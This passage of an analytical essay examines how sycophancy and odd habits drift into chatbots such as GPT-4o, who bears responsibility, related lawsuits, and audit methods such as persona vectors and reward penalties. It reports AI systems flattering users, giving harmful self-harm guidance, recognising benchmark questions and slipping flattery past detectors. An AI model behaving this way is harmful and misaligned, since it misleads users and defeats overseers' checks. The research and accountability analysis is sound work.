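Treating these people simply as victims of flattery would be unfair. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts from the protest, found that some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others saw it as a unique companion. Losing the choice of model turned many complaints into a protest. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also found people arguing about how much power a company should have to change a model they rely on. Outsiders who have never needed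 help understanding or expressing their feelings are badly placed to call relying on a model for it a weakness. Some autistic users had found GPT-4o useful for sorting out their feelings and putting them into words, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time it has not brought it back. The company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Campaigners replied that free users couldn't choose it, and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5. Both sides have a point: a number that depends so heavily on the default is poor evidence of what people would choose, but 0.1% is low even so. (For a service of ChatGPT's size, it could still mean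 hundreds of thousands of people.)

Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers can still build it into their software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends in January 2027. By October 2026 a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, and some campaigners were asking only that OpenAI promise not to delete it. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026.

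The protest shows that people wanted something about GPT-4o, but not that they wanted the flattery. Someone who misses its warmth may not want to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant. Familiarity probably mattered too, since users also complained when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### What a choice of personality changes

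OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but other users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar. One default manner can't suit both groups, so it makes sense to let people choose. OpenAI has added more ways to adjust how ChatGPT responds, and Techzine reports that the company was also working on a version for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults".

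Letting users choose a personality has two advantages over selecting traits by thumbs-up. Someone at the company has to describe each trait before offering it, so a trait is much less likely to go unnoticed. Users also choose in the settings, not while asking about an argument with a sister or a boss, so they are more likely to choose reflectively.

Most people may never change the default, though. ChatGPT has had five tone settings since December 2025, and Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, says that most people have never opened them, but gives no figures. Everyone who leaves the settings alone will still get whatever traits drifted into the default. Training for one personality can also change how the model behaves outside it, as happened when the goblins spread beyond Nerdy.

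The label on a tone setting may also fail to tell users what they are choosing. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants advice in a warm, human style and others the same kind of advice in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how far flattery changed their view of the conflict, so a user who picks a cooler tone may still get the same bad advice. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a warmer tone may also bring more factual errors, which users could not learn from a label that says only "warm".

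### Telling a wanted trait from an exploited weakness

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, it tells him he did nothing wrong, and he presses thumbs-up. The company could ask him a month later whether the advice helped. If users asked this way still preferred the flattering answer, the objection would be much stronger. But the man may still be convinced that he was right and take his sister's silence as further proof, so the company would also have to ask whether he and his sister are speaking.

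Another test is to describe the trait and offer a real alternative, as Amazon's staff did with the clearer Prime page. A chatbot could offer the man a choice between a reply that takes his side and one that considers his sister's. The description has to cover the trait itself, not just the fact that an AI wrote the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Some people will knowingly choose the flattery, and their choice deserves more respect than a thumbs-up from someone who mistook it for a fair assessment. But even if the man chooses it, that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should flatter him, because his sister had no say.

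People's behaviour after a break helps show what they want, because the next video or compliment is no longer in front of them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and in some cases happier. An earlier version of Milli and colleagues' paper (2023) mentions a recommender that estimates what people value on reflection from the timing of their return visits.

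When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it imposed a break of this kind on many users, though developers and some business customers could keep using the model. Some people were still campaigning eight months later, which is decent evidence that they valued the model and weren't just reacting to recent flattery. But people who stopped missing it have no reason to post about it, so the campaign doesn't show how common each reaction was. To find out, OpenAI would have to offer the model again to a random sample of its former users, tell them how it tends to flatter, and count how many accepted. A smoker usually still wants a cigarette after a week without one, so the break would need to be long enough for a habit to fade.

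## Is "nobody decided this" an explanation or an excuse?

Clicks and return visits don't prove that users wanted a trait, so a company can't easily argue that its users made the decision, but it can still argue that nobody did. The table lists a grade for each of the main cases. Amazon has two rows because its cancellation process and its sign-up page have different histories.

| Trait | Who chose the metric | Who first named the trait | How long it then stayed | Grade over time |
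|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed favours quarrels | The News Feed team, 2017 | An employee, 2017 | About three years for the extra points on "angry"; comments still count | Warned of from 2017; accepted by April 2020 |
| Amazon's cancellation process wears people out | Amazon, which counted the cancellations it prevented | Staff who wrote down the goal of retaining people | Nearly seven years | Retention intended from 2016; confusing labels warned of by 2021 |
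| Amazon's sign-up page enrols people by mistake | Amazon, which judged Prime by its subscriber numbers | Amazon's researchers, by 2018 | At least until 2021, apart from a few months in late 2020 | Warned of by 2018; accepted by December 2020 |
| GPT-4o flatters people | OpenAI staff, who added thumbs-up data | The Model Behavior team, before the April 2025 launch | About five days for the April version; the March version stayed the default until August | Warned of at launch; accepted when OpenAI restored the March version |
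| ChatGPT mentions goblins | OpenAI staff, who rewarded the Nerdy style | A safety researcher, November 2025 | About four months, and longer in GPT-5.5 | Unnoticed until November 2025; warned of until OpenAI acted in March 2026 |

Only the goblin case clearly began unnoticed. In the Facebook and GPT-4o cases, somebody inside the company had described the problem by the time the product reached everyone. But these cases may be unusual. Haugen could leak memos about anger only because staff had written them, and there are no such memos about a trait that nobody mentions.

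Once someone who could remove a trait has been told about it, keeping it is a deliberate choice, however the trait began. Lindsay and Ghani made that choice about the sign-up page, and so did OpenAI when it went back to a version it knew was flattering. The period before such a decision is harder to judge. Facebook's feed seems to have spent more than two years at the "warned of" stage, with memos circulating but no recorded decision by top executives. "Nobody decided" may be accurate for those years, but managers also decide who has to read a warning and how soon they must answer it.

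### The argument that drift is an excuse

OpenAI's staff may never have wanted flattery, but they chose to reward approval, and people have long known that flattery wins approval. On this view, saying that the trait "drifted in" doesn't excuse them, because it was a foreseeable result of what they chose to reward.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes a version of this argument from experience. In 2020 the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology, and some of its customers said they depended on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Krueger tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack, and some said adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger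 later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

This is strong evidence that people at OpenAI understood the general danger about five years before the flattering update, but it doesn't show that whoever approved the update knew what it would do. Side effects are also harder to predict than they seem in hindsight. In El and Zou's experiment, the same kind of training increased disinformation in one model's social-media posts and reduced it in the other's. A careful team couldn't have forecast every side effect of a thumbs-up reward, but flattery was an obvious one to test for, and Anthropic already had a test for it in 2022.

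Critics also say that ignorance was convenient. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its pre-release risk framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before the update. Five days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations. This doesn't prove that anyone avoided the subject on purpose. A company can't look for everything, and many users would object to having their conversations searched in this way. The brief also asks who authorised the release and what they knew about sycophancy, and neither answer is on the public record yet.

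The excuse gets weaker with time. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Setting this target wasn't a decision to flatter people, and OpenAI was by then working on tests for sycophancy. But if pursuing the target had made ChatGPT flatter users again, the company could hardly have called it a surprise.

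### The problem of many hands

Suppose a different manager approved each of the forty small releases over which the chatbot became 49% more flattering. An engineer who has since left designed the reward, and a contractor wrote the instructions for raters. An investigator could interview all of them and find nobody who knew enough to have chosen the result.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person did or knew. He also rejects blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each member off. His argument gives little support to companies that plead drift, since he would judge people one at a time, by what they contributed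 and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, and would not excuse ignorance in someone who ought to have found out.

By that standard, the people involved in GPT-4o's April update aren't equally responsible. The engineers who added the thumbs-up data tried something reasonable. The Model Behavior team noticed the flattery and discussed it. Whoever approved the launch had at least heard that the model "felt slightly off" and could have asked what was off. Failing to ask isn't the same as choosing flattery, but a particular person or a small group is responsible for that failure.

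Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The paper's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware locks, poor testing and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the reports. Nissenbaum lists many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies that claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Saying "the model picked it up in training" can work similarly, by making flattery sound like an unavoidable bug.

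The best reason to take drift seriously is that punishing individuals may not prevent the same problem from recurring. If OpenAI had dismissed whoever approved the April update but kept selecting models by user approval, the next model would probably have flattered people too. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where blaming managers for breaking rules would have left in place the rules that allowed the damage.

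But somebody designs the process by setting the launch rule, choosing which traits to measure and deciding whether a tester's doubts can stop a release. In a 2014 article, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for the design of an organisation, so that someone answers for its failures even when no one person caused them. Most of the blame for drift seems to belong with these designers. The forty managers have a fair excuse, and a much better one than the executive who made return visits the test for all forty releases and arranged for nobody to check anything else.

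### How companies can be liable without intent

Courts can often avoid asking who decided. Three parts of US law are particularly relevant, and none requires proof that a company meant to cause harm.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every care. In California, a design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. A heater that tips over easily may fail both tests, even if nobody intended it to cause fires. Judges and juries often ask whether a safer design was practical. To argue that one was for the April update, a lawyer could point to the other candidates that OpenAI had tested.

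Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. What the company knew is relevant, but so is what a careful company in its position would have found out. A rival's three-year-old test for sycophancy would therefore be useful evidence, even if nobody at OpenAI had thought of writing one.

Under the US law that governs the FTC, a business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A page that leads people to sign up for a paid subscription by mistake easily fits this definition, whether a designer drew it or an A/B test selected it.

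Flattery fits less well. Users can't easily avoid flattery they don't notice, and some people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the flattering model "objective". But the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. OpenAI could also argue that the March version's gains in mathematics and science outweighed the harm. A lawsuit usually requires an injury, so most traits that nobody chose, including the goblins, will never reach a court.

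### The social-media trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

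Carelessness was enough for the ordinary damages, which made up half of that $6 million. The other half was punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. So a company can lose without having known about a danger, but it may pay much more if it did know.

Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That focus made the trial a poor test of the "nobody decided this" defence, since somebody designed autoplay and switched it on, which is not how a feed comes to promote quarrels.

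In New Mexico, by contrast, knowledge was part of the verdict. A jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. That phase of the case cost Meta $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to reduce addictive features and limit how long under-17s can spend on the platforms, as AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal. (A $25 billion judgment against Meta in New Mexico in October came from a separate case about privacy and content moderation, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).)

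A larger trial began in Oakland, California, that August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding the harm. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, but Meta settled in the second week. It agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, and to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit displays of "like" counts. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the lawsuit to an investigation that followed newspaper reports on documents Haugen had leaked, beginning with the Wall Street Journal's in 2021.

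Evidence from inside a company matters most when someone has to prove what the company knew. Employees can supply it through testimony as well as documents. A former engineering director testified in August that Zuckerberg had encouraged growth over child safety, as reported in Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Such testimony can help a jury judge a company's priorities, but it is weaker evidence that the company accepted a particular trait.

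More verdicts might have clarified how much intent matters, but the companies have been settling, which can compensate victims and change products without establishing who knew what. The second Los Angeles trial was to be another bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate the value of thousands of similar claims. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection, and its *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday.

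### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By 1 December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

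The dispute also affects how much a trait's history matters. If ChatGPT is a product, the families can concentrate on whether its design was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. If it is a service, they would have to rely more on negligence, which would make the Slack channel, the missing sycophancy test and the emails to Sam Altman more important.

Some claims go further and allege intent. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide" among the allegations in three suits filed in October. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer whose organisation is involved in the litigation, calls the features at issue "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI did make some deliberate decisions, such as restoring the March version of GPT-4o. But deciding to tolerate flattery for a while is very different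 from deciding to encourage suicide, and anyone alleging the latter will need evidence that isn't yet public.

The April update can't explain all of these cases. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His family is suing, alleging that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas to deepen his engagement and romanticised death in response to his suicidal thoughts. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another family's claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medication keeping her alive. Her case may have little to do with flattery. Each family will have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

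*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state governments have also sued the company, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also present the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. That inference is too quick, because a model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Launch memos would be much better evidence of intent.

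### When it is safer not to know

A company may prefer not to look for harm if knowing about it would make the company pay more. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a trait in its chatbot is harming people. If it is, it does $20 million of harm, but only half the victims sue, so the company pays $10 million. A court doubles the payment if the company knew about the harm. Removing the trait would cost $12 million.

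| What the company does | Expected cost now | If courts also double the payment for deliberate ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $5 million | $10 million |
| Looks, and removes the trait if it is harmful | $6 million | $6 million |
| Looks, and keeps the trait anyway | $10 million | $10 million |

Under the present rule, the company saves money by not looking, even though spending $12 million could prevent $20 million of harm. If removing the trait cost only $6 million, looking and removing it would be the cheapest course even under this rule, at an expected cost of $3 million. So the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest where a trait is expensive to remove, as with Amazon's sign-up page.

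Zuckerberg warned of this effect in October 2021, after Haugen's leak. He wrote that attacking companies for studying their own impact would send the message that it is "safer not to look at all". The argument served his interests, but it is sound.

Some evidence suggests that Meta acted on it. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had told Congress that, after the leak, company lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be accurate, because a count of approved studies doesn't show which questions the researchers were allowed to ask. A witness in a 2026 social-media trial also testified that Meta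 took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026).

This is evidence of tighter control at one company, but it doesn't show that the whole industry has cut its research. OpenAI has published at least one uncomfortable result. After GPT-5's release, its staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Lawyers can now quote that number against the company. Firms can also do the research and hide it, as the FTC says Amazon did by marking memos as confidential legal advice.

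The law already limits how far ignorance protects a company. Strict liability applies regardless of what the company knew, and in a negligence case it can lose because it should have known. In some areas of US law, courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge, when someone strongly suspected a fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. But wilful blindness is hard to prove if people were careful not to write down what they suspected. Rules that require companies to assess risks avoid this problem, because a missing assessment is much easier to prove than a suspicion.

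## Which checks before and during training reveal a trait in time?

A company can learn a good deal about how its chatbot treats people before any customer uses it. It can write down the character it wants, inspect the data before training on it, and compare each new model with the last. Any of these can become an organisational check, a fixed point at which someone can see a trait and stop or change the release, but only if the results go to a person with the authority to do so.

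### Writing the character down

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

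*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that touches on flattery. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people most need them, so it should also consider how users might respond if they had more information or time to think. On dependence, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On engagement, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial, and a target for daily users, like the one in OpenAI's October 2025 memo, doesn't obviously break the commitment.

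Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to be sycophantic, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach someone to write code if they just want code that works. Claude should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them.

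Both companies have therefore named flattery and unhealthy dependence as traits they don't want. A written standard helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", as OpenAI puts it, but it doesn't prevent unwanted traits. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the flattering update shipped in April 2025, and no test before launch checked for it. The problem remained eighteen months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users of its free and Go plans to "reduce overly flattering language" on the same day it published its revised Spec, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

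OpenAI says its models can depart from the Spec because training lags behind a change in the text, teaches unwanted behaviour by accident, or doesn't cover every situation. It says a model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The company says it treats accidental departures as serious bugs, and fixes them "by working either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". If it changed the Spec to fit the model, it would be approving a trait that arose by accident. That could be a deliberate choice, provided the people approving the new wording know that the model already behaves that way.

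In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The tests are good for finding rules that a model ignores outright, but they can easily miss a gradual change. With ten questions that test for flattery, a rise from 20% to 29% would mean about one more flattering answer.

The scores and some of the answers also need to reach whoever decides whether to release the model. A broad group from several departments approves changes to the Spec's text, but hardly anyone would vote against a sentence that discourages sycophancy. It is harder to decide whether to release a particular model that flatters in 29% of its answers.

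### Inspecting preference data before training

Written standards describe what a company wants to teach. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can predict what a preference dataset will actually teach before training on it. Earlier audits described what raters had rewarded. Bhalla and colleagues also trained a model on the data to test their predictions.

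They used Dolci, an open dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. The main version of their procedure has five steps:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair, to break the model's internal activity into features such as "bulleted list" or "refusal".
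2. Group features that tend to appear together, because single features are often too narrow to correspond to a behaviour.
3. Group the pairs by what their answers are about, ignoring which answer won.
4. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a feature appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and compare that with the rest of the dataset.
5. Train the model, collect answers from before and after, and check whether the predicted features changed.

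If chosen answers are longer throughout the data, they will contain more of almost every feature. Subtracting the figure for the rest of the data, as in step 4, removes most of that effect. Bhalla and colleagues also split the data in half and kept only the patterns that went in the same direction in both halves.

For features that run through answers of all kinds, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the procedure takes a particular kind of question, such as requests for advice on a sensitive subject, and predicts how the answers to it will change. Its R² was lower, at 0.58, but many of these kinds of question made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may not have changed the answers to them much.

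The researchers also took their test questions from Dolci. A company's customers may ask about other things, and the fit could be worse on those questions.

The audit found several traits that few people would knowingly put into a chatbot. Some pairs rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and after training the model did become less safe on standard tests. Others taught it to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics, to add links (almost always invented) to answers on sensitive topics, to write questionable fan fiction, and to recognise which public benchmark a question came from.

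After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests, but it also refused fewer harmless ones. A manager who saw only the first change might throw out the examples that made the chatbot more willing to answer ordinary questions.

Acting on this audit is cheap because nobody has yet paid for the training run. Its result has to reach someone who knows what the product is for and can remove or replace data. If the engineer who runs the audit finds the physics examples and mentions them only in a notebook, the warning leads to no decision about the trait.

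### Removing what an audit finds

Bhalla and colleagues compared four remedies. Before trying them on Dolci's own faults, they planted five traits in the training data, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They did this by rewriting or adding answers for 5% of the prompts at each stage, which was enough to make the model mention goblins in half its answers on one set of tests.

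| Remedy | How it works | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Leave out the words or examples that carry the trait | Among the best for formatting; removing single words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness |
| Changing the reward | Subtract points in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the trait | Among the best for formatting; the most consistent remedy for lost refusals |
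| Steering | Push the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that it has less reason to learn it | Reduced planted traits; less effective for refusals |
| Prompting | Ask for the trait during training, then drop the request | Reduced planted traits; no consistent gain for refusals |

The last remedy may work, though it seems perverse, because a prompt that tells the model to mention goblins already accounts for the goblins in its training examples, so the model needn't learn to mention them in general. Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit this idea, since habits that a model learned under a distinctive prompt mostly didn't appear without it.

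Real traits were harder to separate than planted ones. When the researchers trained a model to use less bold type, it often also used fewer emoji and tables, because several of their detectors detected a general "formatted" style. They tried to remove the physics sycophancy, the fan fiction, the invented links and the benchmark recognition one at a time. All four fell on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. Training still increased questionable fan fiction after they filtered out the examples of it. The data for the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, contained a much larger group of similar examples.

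General sycophancy hardly changed. The model was already quite sycophantic before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside physics. Changing the reward brought sycophancy back to about its earlier level but no lower, and stronger changes only made the model worse at other tasks. So if an earlier stage of training taught a chatbot to flatter people, an audit of its preference data can find almost no problems.

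Reward changes can also strengthen a trait. When Bhalla and colleagues reversed the sign of their reward adjustment, the model became steadily more playful, but its other abilities declined somewhat. Whoever sets the size and direction of that adjustment is choosing part of the chatbot's character, so a company that wants the choice to be deliberate needs someone senior to review it.

### How big should the penalty be?

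*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a principled way to keep training from increasing a model's agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. They show that a developer can get this model by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

For a single question, the penalty follows from the covariance result. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over its corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, so agreement grows when M₁ is the larger. The smallest correction that stops it growing is

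corrected reward = r − A × (1/β) × log(M₁/M₀)

with no penalty when M₁ is no larger than M₀. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by M₀/M₁, which exactly cancels the growth. It doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how corrections do.

In the earlier example, a flattering answer earned 0.5 more than a plain one, and one round of training at β = 1 raised flattery from 20% to 29%. A penalty of 0.5 keeps flattery at 20%. In the example where most flattery was clumsy but a tenth of it was charming, the penalty needed is 0.94 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.1. A team that calculated the penalty from a gentle trial run would conclude that it didn't need one.

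The method only holds sycophancy at its starting level, so somebody has to look at that 20% and decide whether to accept it. If only the engineers who compute the penalty see the figure, the product may keep the remaining flattery without anyone having chosen it.

It also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the flattering answers, perhaps because they are subtle, and the penalty stays at 0.5 for the rest. After one round, flattery rises only to 22%, so the penalty appears to work. But the missed answers keep their advantage in every round. After five rounds, flattery reaches 45% and the detector misses about three-quarters of it, so its score would show flattery falling throughout.

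A detector that penalised all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. So the detector has to identify when the user's belief is false, which is easy for a belief about a capital city and much harder for one about a business plan. Sycophancy also overlaps with politeness and helpfulness, which Bhalla and colleagues would want to preserve.

### Flagging data with a persona vector

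*Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues working with Anthropic, describes another kind of detector, which measures a model's internal activity. A researcher gives a language model the name of a trait and a short description. The language model then writes instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions to ask under both. The chatbot answers the questions under each set of instructions. The average difference in its internal activity between the two sets of answers is the persona vector, a direction that represents the trait.

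To check a dataset, the researchers measure how far its answers lie along that direction, compared with the model's own answers to the same questions. If the training answers lie further towards sycophancy, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. The check can score a whole dataset or a single example before training starts.

The researchers focused on three traits: sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on many datasets and compared how far each model had moved along a trait's vector with how strongly it then showed that trait. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Because the researchers measured this movement after training, the correlations are more direct evidence that the vectors measure a trait than that the data can be used to forecast it.

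The forecast worked well in a separate test on real conversations. Training on examples that scored high on a trait's vector produced more of that trait than training on random ones, and a language model checking for the trait had missed some of the high-scoring examples. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, tended to score high for sycophancy, and a person screening for flattery might not have thought to check them.

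A company could easily have its training software run this check and delete any example that scores too high. That might work well, but it would also change the product without anyone deciding on the change. Deleting the role-play examples, for instance, might make the chatbot colder with lonely users. Before training, the person responsible for the chatbot's character should see what the safety filter would remove and at what threshold.

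### Traits that nobody has named

Developers can test for sycophancy because someone has already thought of it, but there was no test for goblins. According to OpenAI, they "crept in subtly", without the failed evaluation or spike in a training metric that often reveals ordinary faults. Bhalla and colleagues see the same weakness in rubrics, the marking schemes that some developers use as rewards, because a rubric can only score the properties someone included in it.

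Comparing successive versions of a model partly solves this problem. A developer gives the old and new models the same prompts, from a few thousand to a few million, and looks for systematic differences between their answers. Software can count words or features and rank the differences by size, so nobody has to supply the word "goblin" beforehand. A language model can then describe the biggest differences in plain English for a person to read.

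Bhalla and colleagues' audit ends with a comparison of this kind, between the model before and after DPO. In *Interpretable embeddings with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues also compared answers from different companies' models, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models did. A company might want to keep a habit of asking what the user meant, if it knew about it. They also studied how OpenAI's models had changed over time, and found unexpected phrases that triggered particular responses in Tulu-3, an open model that had learned them from its training data.

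OpenAI compared model versions and found a clear rise in the use of "goblin", but only after a safety researcher had asked colleagues to count the word. The company says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing models' behaviour, but its account doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would detect the next odd habit without a tip from an employee.

Detecting a change in a rare trait takes many answers. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 answer in 1,000 (an invented rate) and its successor does so 175% more often. In 1,000 answers from each, the developer would expect about 1 mention from the first model and 3 from the second, a difference that could easily be chance. In 50,000 answers from each, the expected counts would be about 50 and 138, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. But if the developer searches 10,000 features and flags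 every difference that chance alone would produce 1 time in 100, the search will also produce about 100 false alarms. The developer therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a second batch of answers to retest the flagged features.

When flattery grows by 1% a release, as in the earlier example, only a comparison with a much older version will show it. A company that deletes or stops running its old models can't make that comparison.

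Most of the differences will be harmless, so somebody has to read a long list to find the ones that matter. A new reluctance to tell people they are wrong might appear near the bottom, below shorter paragraphs and fewer semicolons. Whoever shortens that list for an executive decides which traits the executive can accept or refuse, much as the people who wrote NASA's summaries did with the O-rings. Before the next model starts training, the list should reach someone who can order more training. OpenAI, for example, found out why its models mentioned goblins so often only after GPT-5.5 was already in training.

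Removing a trait may be easier than identifying and measuring it. Bhalla and colleagues could reduce the goblins they had planted because they knew what to look for and could count the results. OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data only after someone had noticed them.

Not every named trait is easy to remove, though. Bhalla and colleagues struggled to reduce general sycophancy even though several tests for it already existed. A chatbot trained to score well on a sycophancy test may also become curt, or learn to flatter in ways the test doesn't cover. So the manager who decides whether to use a fix needs to see the comparison with the old model as well as the improved score. Someone also needs to be responsible for the list of traits to test for, since a trait missing from the list won't be tested.

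## Which checks at launch and afterwards force a decision?

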